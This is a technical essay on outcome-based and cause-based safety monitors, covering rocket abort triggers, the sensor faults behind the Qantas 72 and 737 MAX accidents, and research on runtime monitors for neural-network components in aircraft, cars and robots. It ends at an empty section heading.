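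Before Artemis II, the rocket's first crewed flight, engineers simulated failures of the three inertial sensors that measure its motion. The *Artemis II Inertial Sensor Failure & Abort Condition Study* assessed how well the detection thresholds caught failures that could lead to the loss of the mission or crew. The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, describes a separate Emergency Detection System that monitors the ascent for major failures and can trigger an escape.

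Artemis II lifted off on 1 April 2026 and splashed down on 10 April. According to NASA's *Into the Light* (2026), the rocket discarded its launch abort system 3 minutes and 18 seconds after liftoff, as planned for a normal ascent. NASA (2026) has since reported first assessments of the capsule, rocket and launch pad but does not appear to have published a detailed study of how the abort triggers performed.

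One crewed flight without a false abort is some evidence against gross errors, such as a threshold that ordinary winds would cross, but it cannot confirm the intended rates. Even a trigger that caused a false abort on half of all flights would have a one-in-four chance of causing none in two flights. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 7 in 100,000, NASA would need about 43,000 consecutive flights without a false abort. To show that it is below one in a million, NASA would need about 3 million.

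## When the monitor's own measurement is wrong

An outcome-based monitor acts on a measured state, and the measurement can be wrong while the system is safe. The abort thresholds for Ares I and SLS, for example, keep false aborts rare only if the sensors measure the rocket's motion correctly. If the tank's pressure gauge sticks at 11 bar, the 10-bar switch cuts off the heater even though the pressure is normal. This does little harm, but a similar error in an airliner can push the nose down.

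An outcome-based monitor's main advantage is that it responds to a dangerous reading whatever the cause, but this means it also responds when the cause is a broken sensor. When the real hazard is rare, broken sensors can cause most of the alarms. Suppose an airliner comes close to a stall once in 10 million flight hours, and its sensor falsely indicates a stall once in a million. Ten out of eleven alarms will be false. If a check on the sensor removed 99 per cent of the false readings, ten out of eleven alarms would be real.

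### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet, and again less than three minutes later. The pilots had not commanded either movement. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), attributes both to the aircraft's flight envelope protection, which responded to false angle-of-attack readings. The first command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. The accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

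The A330 has three units that supply air data such as speed and angle of attack. Two minutes before the first pitch-down, one of them began to send brief false values, or spikes. The ATSB concludes that the unit probably labelled the value of one quantity as another, but investigators never established what started the fault. The unit marked its false air data as valid. The other two units worked normally throughout, so the flight computers had two correct readings to compare with the wrong one.

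For most quantities, the computers used the middle of the three values, which one bad unit cannot distort much. Angle of attack was an exception because of where the sensors are. One is on the left of the fuselage and the other two are close together on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount, and the middle value is then wrong too. The computers therefore averaged the left reading with one from the right, and ATSB describes how they filtered the result:

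1. The computer compared the three readings 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, the computer ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. As soon as either of the two averaged readings differed too much from the middle value, the computer held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, it took one new average without first checking that the readings agreed, and without its usual limit on how fast the average could change.
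4. It then returned to normal operation, with that limit back in force.

The third step is safe if, by then, a faulty sensor has recovered or has been wrong long enough for the computer to have rejected it. A single spike caused no trouble, but on flight 72 a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with roughly these values.

| Time since the first spike began | Left reading | Right reading | Value the computer used |
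|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | First spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | 26° |
| 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |
| 3.0 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Low enough for the command to stop |

The false value of 26° activated two mechanisms at once. The one that prevents stalls moved the elevators by 4°, and the one that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed added 6°. The limit on the rate of change normally keeps false values out, but here it slowed the return to the correct one. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no influence on the aircraft's pitch.

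A cruder check, a range limit on each sensor's reading before averaging, would have stopped this spike. The computers switched to a mode without stall protection if the angle they were using lay outside the range from −10° to 30°, but they applied this limit after averaging, and the average of 26° was within it. Checking each sensor's range would not have been enough for the whole flight, though, because one of the spikes in the simulation that matched the second pitch-down was only 16.9°.

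ATSB knows of only this one pitch-down of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours. The certification rules allowed up to 10 per 100 million for an effect this severe, so the system met its target even though the reviews, tests and simulations during its development had all missed the flaw. Airbus has since redesigned the filter so that, according to ATSB, false data from any one unit cannot affect it.

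### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was involved in the aircraft's two fatal crashes, relied on only one of them. MCAS tilts the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down when the angle of attack passes a threshold. According to the US aviation regulator's summary of its review (FAA, 2020), Boeing added MCAS so that the control column would feel as heavy near a stall as the regulations require. MCAS is therefore a handling aid and not strictly a safety monitor, but its trigger is outcome-based because it acts on a high angle of attack whatever the cause.

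At low speeds, one MCAS command could move the stabilizer by 2.5° at 0.27° per second, which took just over nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabilizer. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high five seconds later, it began a new command. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of how far earlier ones had already moved it. A pilot who reversed only 1.5° of each 2.5° command would have been 4° out of trim after four rounds.

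On 28 October 2018, mechanics replaced the left sensor on a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, found that the replacement read 21° too high and that the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew cut electric power to the stabilizer. They landed safely but did not mention cutting the power when they reported the flight's malfunctions.

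The aircraft took off again the following morning as flight 610. The stall warning began to shake the captain's control column as the nose wheel left the runway, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS works only when the flaps are up. KNKT records that it activated 17 times in just over four minutes after the crew retracted the flaps for the second time, for between one and seven seconds each time. The crew trimmed back after every activation, and after the seventeenth the stabilizer was still close to its earlier position. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed and answering air traffic control. The crew did not identify the problem as a runaway stabilizer, for which the remedy was to use the same switches as the previous crew. The aircraft crashed soon afterwards, killing all 189 people on board.

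The FAA concluded from the earlier flight that an average crew could handle the failure with existing procedures, but ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The entry *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* on the aviation safety site SKYbrary describes another false reading from the left sensor, which began seconds after the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off. Eventually the pilots could not overcome MCAS with either the control column or the electric trim.

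Boeing had counted on the pilots as the last layer of protection. FlightGlobal's *Boeing wrongly assumed pilots would quickly trim out MCAS* reports that the company expected them to pull back on the column first and then trim away the force. KNKT also found, as quoted by the trade site AirInsight, that the simulator tests for the hazard assessment never let a false activation run to the full 2.5°. The tests therefore did not examine the pilots' workload after repeated activations.

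### The redesign of MCAS

The FAA required changes to the measurement, the repetition and the strength of the command before the aircraft could return to service.

| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One sensor | Both sensors. MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time |
| Repetition | A new command five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switch | One activation until the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold |
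| Authority | Up to 2.5° each time, whatever the total | Up to 2.5° per activation, and MCAS shuts off before the total leaves the pilots unable to hold level flight with the column alone |
| Message that the sensors disagree | Only with an optional gauge | On every aircraft |

Two working sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage can differ slightly because of mechanical tolerances and uneven airflow, and the 5.5° threshold allows for this. At one point on flight 610, the left sensor read 18° and the right one −3°, a difference of 21°, which is almost four times the new threshold.

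For smaller differences, the computer takes the median of the two current readings and its previous result. Suppose the true angle is steady at 2° and one sensor swings between −2° and 6°. The computer's result stays at 2°, whereas an average would swing between 0° and 4°.

Comparing two sensors can show that one of them is wrong but not which one, so the only safe response to a large difference is to stop using both. This is acceptable for MCAS because pilots can finish the flight without it. If the electronics detect a broken circuit in one sensor, however, MCAS keeps using the other with nothing to check it against. A second fault could then cause a false activation, but the limit on MCAS's authority allows only one, of at most 2.5°.

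Boeing also had each of the two flight control computers recalculate the other's trim commands. If the results differ for a total of one second, the computer that detects the difference takes over. The FAA asked for this after a review found an unlikely computer fault that pilots could have contained only by responding promptly.

### Sensor data qualification

The 5.5° comparison is itself a cause-based monitor, because it triggers on one specific fault, a false angle-of-attack reading. It responds by disabling an outcome-based trigger. The SLS software's check for corrupted readings, which NASA calls sensor data qualification, protects abort triggers in a similar way. *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology* (Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to estimate the check's benefit. The failure rates used in the paper are a mixture of published and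 fictitious values.

One example is a trigger for low pressure in a propellant tank. The normal pressure is 40 pounds per square inch, and the trigger recommends an abort if the average of four sensors falls below 25. A broken sensor may read zero or 60, the top of its scale.

| Real pressure | Readings | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40, 40, 40, 0 | 30 | No abort, correctly |
| 40 | 40, 40, 0, 0 | 20 | False abort |
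| 20 | 20, 20, 20, 60 | 30 | Missed detection |

A false abort requires two bad sensors, but a single one can hide a real loss of pressure. The qualification software discards any reading close to zero or 60 before the computer averages the rest. The averages then become 40, 40 and 20, and the trigger acts correctly each time. Melcher and colleagues chose averaging to keep the example simple. Using only the two middle readings would have prevented the missed detection but not the false abort.

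Failures that leave a sensor reading somewhere between zero and full scale are harder to analyze. In the example, each sensor fails 42 times per million hours. In 10.4 of these failures the reading drops to zero. In the other 31.6, caused by a crack or gradual degradation, it can settle at any value. Calculating how often these failures would make the trigger err would take a large simulation, so Melcher and colleagues assume the worst in both directions. They count all 31.6 as failures to zero when they calculate false aborts, and count them again as failures to full scale when they calculate missed detections. Both results are deliberately too high, so if a trigger still meets its requirements, engineers need no finer analysis.

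On these assumptions, the trigger without qualification causes up to 5.7 false aborts per 10 million flights. Qualification prevents 0.8 of them but adds 0.2, because its software can fail. It reduces false aborts by a net 11 per cent or so and missed detections by about 10 per cent. The gain is small because about 86 per cent of the false aborts come from faults in the flight computers, which sensor checks cannot prevent.

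Even this gain may be overstated, because the calculation assumes that the software catches every sensor failure. Three-quarters of these failures leave the reading at an intermediate value, which a check for readings near zero or full scale could miss. The Lion Air sensor had a fault of this kind. An angle of 18° is plausible, so only a comparison with other measurements could show that the reading was false.

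### Confirming a detection

The abort triggers in this design also require confirmation. A flight computer recommends an abort only if the pressure stays below the threshold for a set period, so a momentary drop has no effect.

Below 500 feet, the A330's stall protection acted only after the angle of attack had been too high for two seconds. By then, the system would already have rejected a sensor that was wrong for more than one second, so the ATSB concludes that spikes like those on flight 72 could not have activated the protection near the ground. Above 500 feet, the protection acted at once. In the first pitch-down, the false angle stayed above the threshold for about 1.8 seconds, so a two-second rule would have narrowly blocked the command. It might not have blocked the command in the second pitch-down, during which the pilots had no influence on pitch for about 2.8 seconds.

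Confirming a reading uses up warning time. The hypothetical rocket with a jammed nozzle had 0.48 seconds to spare at the one-in-a-million threshold, so waiting half a second to confirm would leave the crew too little time to escape.

Waiting also doesn't help when the error is lasting. The sensor on flight 610 was wrong by the same 21° throughout, and no delay would have exposed it. The monitor then has to check the reading against a second measurement, preferably of a different kind. *Knowing When to Stop* (Fussell and Rahaman, 2018), a NASA presentation with invented but realistic figures, compares several arrangements in which a high reading starts an abort. One sensor misses a needed abort 1 time in 120,000. Adding a sensor for another quantity, such as temperature as well as pressure, lowers this to less than 1 in a billion, because different instruments seldom fail for the same reason.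 But since either sensor can start an abort, needless aborts rise from 1 in 670,000 to 1 in 250,000.

Requiring three of four sensors to agree reduces both kinds of error, much as voting does in process plants. The extra software then becomes the main source of error. In Fussell and Rahaman's figures, the sensors alone cause one error of either kind in 830,000, and the sensors and software together cause one in 310,000.

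### When the healthy sensor loses the vote

Comparing sensors works only if most of them are right. Suppose the A330's left sensor correctly reads 2° while both right-hand sensors read about 15°. The middle value is then about 15°, and the left sensor's reading is far from it. After a second the computer rejects the left sensor and uses the average of the two false readings. Airbus identified this possibility when it designed the aircraft, but judged a simultaneous failure of two units to be "extremely improbable".

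That judgement depends on the units failing independently. In the tank example of Melcher and colleagues, all the leading causes of false aborts and missed detections were shared faults, such as loose cables or a design error, that disabled several components at once. Shared faults are also the main cause of failure among voting sensors in process plants.

Rejecting a sensor also leaves fewer sensors to check the next one. *Optimization of Second Fault Detection Thresholds to Maximize Mission Probability of Success* addresses this problem for the inertial navigation system on SLS, which must detect a second faulty sensor after losing the first. The method varies the detection thresholds during ascent and tunes them on simulated failures to maximize the rocket's chance of reaching orbit while keeping false detections low.

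Flight 72 shows how a check can reject equipment that is working as designed. Each A330 flight computer has two halves that calculate the same commands and compare results. The halves sampled the angle of attack at slightly different moments, so their results briefly disagreed during the spikes. After the first pitch-down, one computer lost control of the elevators and another shut down. More computers dropped out during the second pitch-down, and the aircraft lost both its automatic trim and its stall protection. Losing the stall protection happened to help, because the false data could then cause only 6° of elevator movement instead of 10°.

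### Trigger, measurement or response

Both aircraft had outcome-based triggers, and critics of such triggers can fairly cite these cases. But flight 610 had a second outcome-based trigger, the stall warning, which relied on the same faulty sensor. It wrongly shook the captain's control column for most of the flight, which was distracting, but it could not move the stabilizer. On the previous flight, the crew disabled MCAS and landed safely with the column still shaking. The two triggers differed in the response they produced, which in MCAS was strong, repeated and hard to recognise.

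The accidents are therefore clearer evidence against unchecked measurements and forceful responses than against triggering on the outcome. Not every remedy suits every system, though. Boeing could limit the authority of MCAS because the system still works with weaker commands. An escape motor cannot fire at half strength, so an abort trigger has to rely on checking its sensors and confirming their readings.

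Defenders of outcome-based triggers also point out that cause-based monitors read the same sensors. On the tank, a drifting vent-flow meter could make a cause-based monitor evacuate the room for a leak that did not exist. Such a monitor usually needs more instruments than a pressure switch, and each can fail. It can also go wrong without a false reading, as when Ariane 5's self-checks shut down two healthy units.

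Cause-based monitors have one advantage here, which is that they compare different quantities. If the tank's gauge sticks at 11 bar, the vent flow still matches the heater's power, and the liquid is cooler than its boiling point at 11 bar. Together, these readings suggest that the gauge is wrong. A designer can add the same comparison to the 10-bar switch, but this requires two more instruments and a model of the tank. If the model is wrong, the switch could then fail to act in a real emergency.

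## Learned components in aircraft, vehicles and robots

A neural network can produce a wrong measurement even when every sensor works. It learns its task from examples, such as runway photographs labelled with the aircraft's position, and nobody writes down the rule it uses. Engineers therefore cannot list its faults in advance or say exactly which inputs it will get wrong. Many researchers have concentrated on a cause-based trigger, which fires when an input looks unlike the network's training data, even though the difficulty of predicting faults seems to strongly favour monitoring outcomes.

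### Where to put the monitor

An aircraft taxiing along a runway is a common test case. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, used it in a 2020 demonstration of runtime assurance for a learned component. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) study a simulated version in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*. A camera photographs the runway, and a network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. A simple controller then steers the aircraft towards the centreline. The aircraft must stay within 5 m of it.

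Such a system offers three places for a monitor.

| Place | Example of a trigger | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Network's input | The image is much darker than the training images | Cause-based |
| Network's output | The estimated position jumps several metres between images | Cause-based |
| State of the aircraft | GPS shows the aircraft approaching 5 m from the centreline | Outcome-based |

Designers specify the conditions in which a system may operate, such as road type, speed range and weather, and call them the operational design domain. A monitor that stops a car in fog is cause-based, because fog is a reason the network may err but does not harm anyone by itself.

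Where a monitor checks the system affects which failures it can detect. Sharifi and colleagues report that in many runs with a simulated aircraft, the system mistook an imaginary line for the centreline and followed it, more than 5 m to one side of the real one. The network's estimates would look steady and close to zero in such a run, so a check for sudden jumps would miss the error. A monitor that compared the aircraft's GPS position with the runway map would detect it at once.

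### Unfamiliar inputs as a warning of error

Out-of-distribution detection is the usual way to monitor a network's input. The monitor learns what the training data look like and rejects inputs that differ too much from them. Its designers assume that the network is reliable on familiar inputs and unreliable on others. The trigger is therefore cause-based, because the unfamiliar input counts as the fault.

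In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) describe two ways this assumption fails. A network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, so that the monitor rejects a good answer, or it may get a familiar input wrong, so that the monitor accepts a bad one. They also point out that "unfamiliar" has no clear definition. In one example, they took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, brightened the photographs by increasing amounts, and measured how often the network was still right.

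The first two columns below give their figures. The other two are calculated from them for a hypothetical detector that rejects every brightened photograph and no others, assuming half the photographs are brightened.

| Brightness factor | Network's accuracy | Share of all errors the detector catches | Share of rejected answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% | – | – |
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
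| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At a factor of 2, this detector would perform its own task perfectly but still miss a quarter of the network's errors. Four out of five of the network's answers that it rejected would be correct.

Guérin and colleagues tested the objection more widely. They paired each of three standard image sets with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three of the nine contained objects from classes the network had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images altered deliberately to fool the network. Testing each pairing on two network designs gave 54 scenarios. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could work out what a perfect detector would do.

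Such a detector did best with images of new classes, which the network always gets wrong because the correct answer isn't among its options. Even there, it missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most scenarios, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share with distorted or deliberately altered images, and it also rejected many correct answers.

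The researchers also ranked six real monitors by how well they recognised unfamiliar images and by how well they caught the network's errors, and the two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but the comparison on unfamiliar images did not show this. A designer who chose a monitor by its published score for unfamiliar images could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

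They propose scoring monitors on the network's errors. Most existing detectors can be scored this way without modification, but the approach also suggests a small improvement to the monitors. Designers usually give a monitor all the training images as examples of safe inputs, including the few that the network gets wrong. When the researchers left those out, Outside-the-Box caught an average of 77 per cent of errors instead of 75, while rejecting almost no additional correct answers.

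Defenders of out-of-distribution detection can reply that a monitor in service has no access to the correct answer, so it has to rely on indirect signs of error, such as unfamiliar inputs. An unfamiliar input also means nobody has tested the network in those conditions, which a cautious operator may want to know even if the network's answer is right.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

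A network's error is still only a possible cause of harm. If a car's network fails to notice a pedestrian on the pavement, the car may drive past safely. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, a paper with the same lead author, therefore propose judging a monitor by what happens to the whole system. They give each situation a safety score and a separate mission score, then compare the averages with and without the monitor:

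- **Safety gain** = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- **Residual hazard** = safety with a perfect network − safety with the real network and its monitor
- **Availability cost** = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it

The first two always add up to the hazard that the unmonitored network creates.

In an invented example, a delivery robot makes 100 trips. Its network makes a serious error on 40 of them, but only 10 trips end in a collision. The other 90 reach their destination. Engineers add a monitor that stops the robot on 30 trips. The network has made an error on 28 of these trips, 8 of which would have ended in a collision.

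If a trip scores 1 for safety when there is no collision and 0 otherwise, the monitor raises average safety from 0.90 to 0.98. A perfect network would raise it to 1. The monitor also stops 22 trips that would have ended well, so completed trips fall from 90 to 68. The middle column of the table shows the same monitor scored on network errors, where each error caught counts as a gain, each error missed as a remaining hazard and each stop without an error as a loss.

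| | Judged on network errors | Judged on collisions and completed trips |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Residual hazard | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Availability cost | 0.02 | 0.22 |

With the monitor running, the robot fails to complete nearly a quarter of the deliveries it would otherwise have made. The robot's owner would notice this loss, even though the monitor seems to have almost no downside when judged on errors.

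Guerin and colleagues found a larger gap in a driving simulator. A car with a pedestrian detector drove down a city street until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The researchers ran 53 versions with disturbances such as smoke, rain, sun flare and missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost too much contrast or if detected objects appeared and vanished implausibly. Judged on the detector's errors, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. Judged on accidents, it prevented half of them, with a safety gain and a residual hazard of 0.075 each, but its availability cost, measured as lost driving time, was 0.800. The researchers ended each run as soon as the car braked, which maximized the driving time lost to each needless stop, but a car that stopped so often would still be useless.

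A needless intervention can also reduce safety. In a third test, a drone had to make an emergency landing in a city, and its monitor checked each landing site the network proposed. When the monitor rejected a good site, the drone sometimes had no safe alternative. The safety gain was 0.805 when the researchers judged each site separately and 0.108 when they judged where the drone landed.

### Forecasting a safety metric

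A monitor can try to predict accidents directly. Sharifi and colleagues do this for the taxiing aircraft with a safety metric, the aircraft's distance from the centreline minus the permitted 5 m. The metric is negative while the aircraft is within the limit and reaches zero at the limit. A second metric does the same for heading, with a limit of 5 degrees.

The monitor is itself a neural network that forecasts time series. It receives the last nine seconds of the safety metric and of the taxiing network's estimates, along with facts about the run such as cloud cover and the time of day. It forecasts the metric for the next three seconds, roughly the time a person needs to take over. The monitor needs no access to the taxiing network's training data or internal workings, whereas a typical out-of-distribution detector needs at least the training data. This matters to manufacturers whose suppliers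 keep both secret.

The forecast is a range of possible values, and the designer chooses which percentile the monitor uses. A monitor that uses the median triggers when a violation is more likely than not, while one that uses the 99.5th percentile triggers when there is even a small chance of a violation. Four forecasting models were trained on 1,996 simulated runs and tested on later parts of the same runs. The table gives the results for the best model, the Temporal Fusion Transformer.

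| Limit | Part of the forecast used | Violations predicted | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m from the centreline | Median | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| 5 m from the centreline | 99.5th percentile | Almost 100% | 92.4% |
| 5 degrees of heading | Median | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| 5 degrees of heading | 97.5th percentile | 85.7% | 45.1% |
| 5 degrees of heading | 99.5th percentile | 93.2% | 30.8% |

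The results for distance are impressive but probably overstate the method's predictive ability. An aircraft that follows an imaginary line stays outside the limit for a long time, so once it is outside, it is easy to predict that it will still be outside three seconds later. Heading violations were rarer, and predicting most of them meant that about two in three warnings would be false. The test also used later parts of the training runs, so it provides little evidence of how the forecaster would perform in weather or on runways that were not in its training data.

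The same approach worked less well on a simulated lane-keeping car, for which the researchers had only 175 short recordings. At the 99.5th percentile, the best forecaster missed about 2 violations on average but raised 97 false warnings for roughly 145 correct ones.

### Monitoring safety directly in unfamiliar conditions

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor designed for conditions outside a forecaster's training data. It starts with a small simulation in which a network balances a pole on a moving cart. The system is safe if the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. The researchers varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, so that the cart moved in ways that were absent from the network's training data. In many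 of these settings, a measure of familiarity fell sharply while the pole stayed up. An out-of-distribution detector would have raised needless alarms in those runs.

Their own monitor predicts a vehicle's next five positions from its last five, without using familiarity. It then calculates the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle and subtracts the required distance to get a predicted margin. If a model car must stay 0.3 m from the walls and the monitor predicts that it will come within 0.45 m, the margin is 0.15 m.

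The predicted margin may be too large, so the monitor needs an allowance for error. Conformal prediction sets this allowance from past prediction errors. Suppose the predicted margin exceeded the actual margin by at most 0.2 m in 90 per cent of earlier cases. If new cases resemble those, an allowance of 0.2 m should be enough about 90 per cent of the time. The monitor therefore triggers an alarm whenever the predicted margin is below 0.2 m, as it is for the car in the example.

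In unfamiliar conditions, new cases do not resemble earlier ones and the 90 per cent no longer holds. Lin and colleagues use adaptive conformal prediction, which corrects the allowance while the system runs. With *δ* for the target share of misses, *δ*<sub>t</sub> for the share the monitor currently aims for and *γ* for the speed of correction, the rule is

***δ*<sub>t+1</sub> = *δ*<sub>t</sub> + *γ*(*δ* − *e*<sub>t</sub>)**

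Here *e*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the allowance was too small at the latest check and 0 if it was enough. The researchers set *δ* to 0.1 and *γ* to 0.005. Each miss then lowers *δ*<sub>t</sub> by 0.0045, which enlarges the allowance, and each success raises *δ*<sub>t</sub> by 0.0005. Nine successes balance one miss, so in the long run the allowance is too small at about one step in ten, whatever the conditions.

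The guarantee limits only the average share of misses, which with these settings is at most 10 per cent plus 21/*T* over *T* steps. The longest runs of the model car lasted 200 steps, for which the limit is 20.5 per cent, or 41 steps. All 41 misses could occur in a row just before a crash and still be within the guarantee.

A larger allowance also causes more false alarms. To limit them, the researchers added incremental learning. The monitor saves the cases it predicted badly, groups similar ones together and trains an extra predictor for each group. During later runs, it uses whichever predictor suits the vehicle's recent movement.

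The researchers tested the monitor on two simulated vehicles steered by neural networks. The first was a model racing car that drove round a square of corridors 1.5 m wide, sensing the walls with 21 laser beams. The researchers removed up to five beams or added random noise to the readings. The second was a racing car on a two-lane track. Its network had trained with one other vehicle on the track, and in the tests there were up to five. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of violations detected, followed by the percentage of alarms that were correct.

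| Monitor | Model car, five beams missing | Model car, strongest noise | Racing car, up to five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with no allowance | 48 / 100 | 79 / 97 | 82 / 71 |
| Conformal prediction | 56 / 85 | 90 / 79 | 90 / 67 |
| Robust conformal prediction | 45 / 87 | 63 / 87 | 77 / 71 |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | 56 / 92 | 96 / 61 | 97 / 54 |
| Adaptive, with incremental learning | 94 / 76 | 98 / 79 | 98 / 59 |

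Robust conformal prediction, an earlier method, allows for a limited change in conditions. The changes in these tests always exceeded that limit, so its guarantee did not apply. The full method detected the most violations in all three tests and gave nearly the maximum five steps of warning.

The extra predictors in the last row had learned from cases collected in the same unfamiliar conditions, so a vehicle that meets a condition for the first time has only the adaptive allowance. With five beams missing, the monitor with only this allowance detected 56 per cent of violations, no more than ordinary conformal prediction. The monitor therefore copes better with a new condition after some experience of it than on first contact, when an unforeseen failure is most dangerous.

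The study also doesn't compare its monitor with an out-of-distribution detector on either car, which would be the comparison most relevant to its argument, though it does compare the monitor with other ways of predicting a violation. The cart-pole example shows that an out-of-distribution detector can raise needless alarms, but the study doesn't measure how many it would raise on a racetrack.

### Testing whether the safety argument still holds

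A third approach monitors whether the argument that the system is safe holds. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply it to systems with random disturbances. A barrier certificate assigns each state a number *B*, which plays a similar role to the quantity in the control-barrier condition, except that higher values mean more danger. *B* is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and on average does not rise from one step to the next.

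These properties limit the chance of an accident. If *B* starts at 0.05 and cannot rise on average, it can reach 1 in at most 5 per cent of runs, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.05. The system therefore stays safe with probability at least 95 per cent. But when a neural network has learned *B* from data, the third property may be false, or may become false when a motor wears or the robot picks up a heavier load.

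The monitor tests that property by imaginary betting. A gambler starts each run with a stake of 1 and at every step may bet that *B* will rise. If the certificate is valid, *B* doesn't rise on average and no betting strategy can expect to make money. The chance that the gambler ever multiplies the stake by ten is then at most one in ten. With *M*<sub>t</sub> for the gambler's money and *λ*<sub>t</sub> for the size of the bet,

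***M*<sub>t+1</sub> = *M*<sub>t</sub> × (1 + *λ*<sub>t</sub>(*B*<sub>t+1</sub> − *B*<sub>t</sub>))**

The monitor triggers when *M*<sub>t</sub> reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the false alarm probability that the designer will accept. The probability of a false alarm in each run is then at most *α*, however long the run is and whenever someone chooses to stop it. This guarantee is stronger than one about a long-run average, but it does not limit missed detections. If the designer wants a limit for all runs together, *α* has to be divided among them. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs below 5 per cent, *α* would have to be 0.0005 for each run, and the stake would have to grow 2,000-fold to trigger the monitor.

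Whether the monitor raises an alarm depends partly on the size of the bets. Suppose *α* is 0.1 and *B* falls from 0.20 to 0.05, then climbs to 0.50. A gambler who always bets the maximum ends with 0.50/0.20, or 2.5 times the stake, and the monitor raises no alarm. A gambler who bets nothing during the fall and then bets on the climb could end with up to 0.50/0.05, or 10 times the stake, which is enough for an alarm. Cao and colleagues use the second kind of strategy, betting only when *B* has recently been rising.

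This monitor is hard to classify because it fires in the same way whatever has made the certificate invalid but, like a residual test, does not predict that the system will leave the safe set. In one of the study's simulations, an added disturbance made a valid certificate invalid, and the monitor triggered in 47 per cent of a million runs, although the system never left the safe set. The alarms were correct in that the certificate no longer applied, but an operator would have seen nearly half a million needless stops.

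### A monitored robot arm

The researchers also tried the monitor on a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements). The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers introduced six faults. Some rotated the arm's commands by 90 degrees or more, and others pushed the hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. When the monitor triggered, the arm stopped and locked its brakes.

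The stop reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 to 19 out of 180 runs with faults (46.11 to 10.56 per cent). The arm completed its task in only two fewer runs (6.67 to 5.56 per cent), because it rarely succeeded with these faults even without the stop. The monitor never triggered when there was no fault.

The monitor triggered in 137 of the faulty runs, so at least 54 alarms came in runs that would have stayed inside the workspace. These alarms did little harm here, but they would do more if the arm could work around the fault. In most of the remaining unsafe runs, the arm left the workspace before the gambler had won enough to trigger an alarm, in some cases within 35 to 39 steps.

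These results also depend on an "impatient" setting, which uses a looser threshold than the basic guarantee allows and makes an alarm easier to raise early in the run. With *α* at 0.1 and runs of 300 steps, the three settings compared give the following results.

| Setting | Limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs with the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient (easier to trigger early) | 27% | 10.56% |
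| Standard | 10% | 22.22% |
| Patient (harder to trigger early) | 10% | 36.11% |

Keeping the 10 per cent guarantee would thus have at least doubled the number of unsafe runs. The larger improvement came from using the recorded runs to correct the model's movements. The arm then completed 56.11 per cent of its tasks and left the workspace in 0.56 per cent of runs.

Other researchers try to detect failing robot models without a certificate. Cao and colleagues cite work by Rao and others that applies the cumulative-sum test described earlier for residuals, with a threshold set from successful runs. Cao and colleagues did not use this test as a baseline in their main comparison because their own monitor needs no examples of successful runs, so it is unclear which method would stop a failing arm sooner.

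### When the monitor needs perception too

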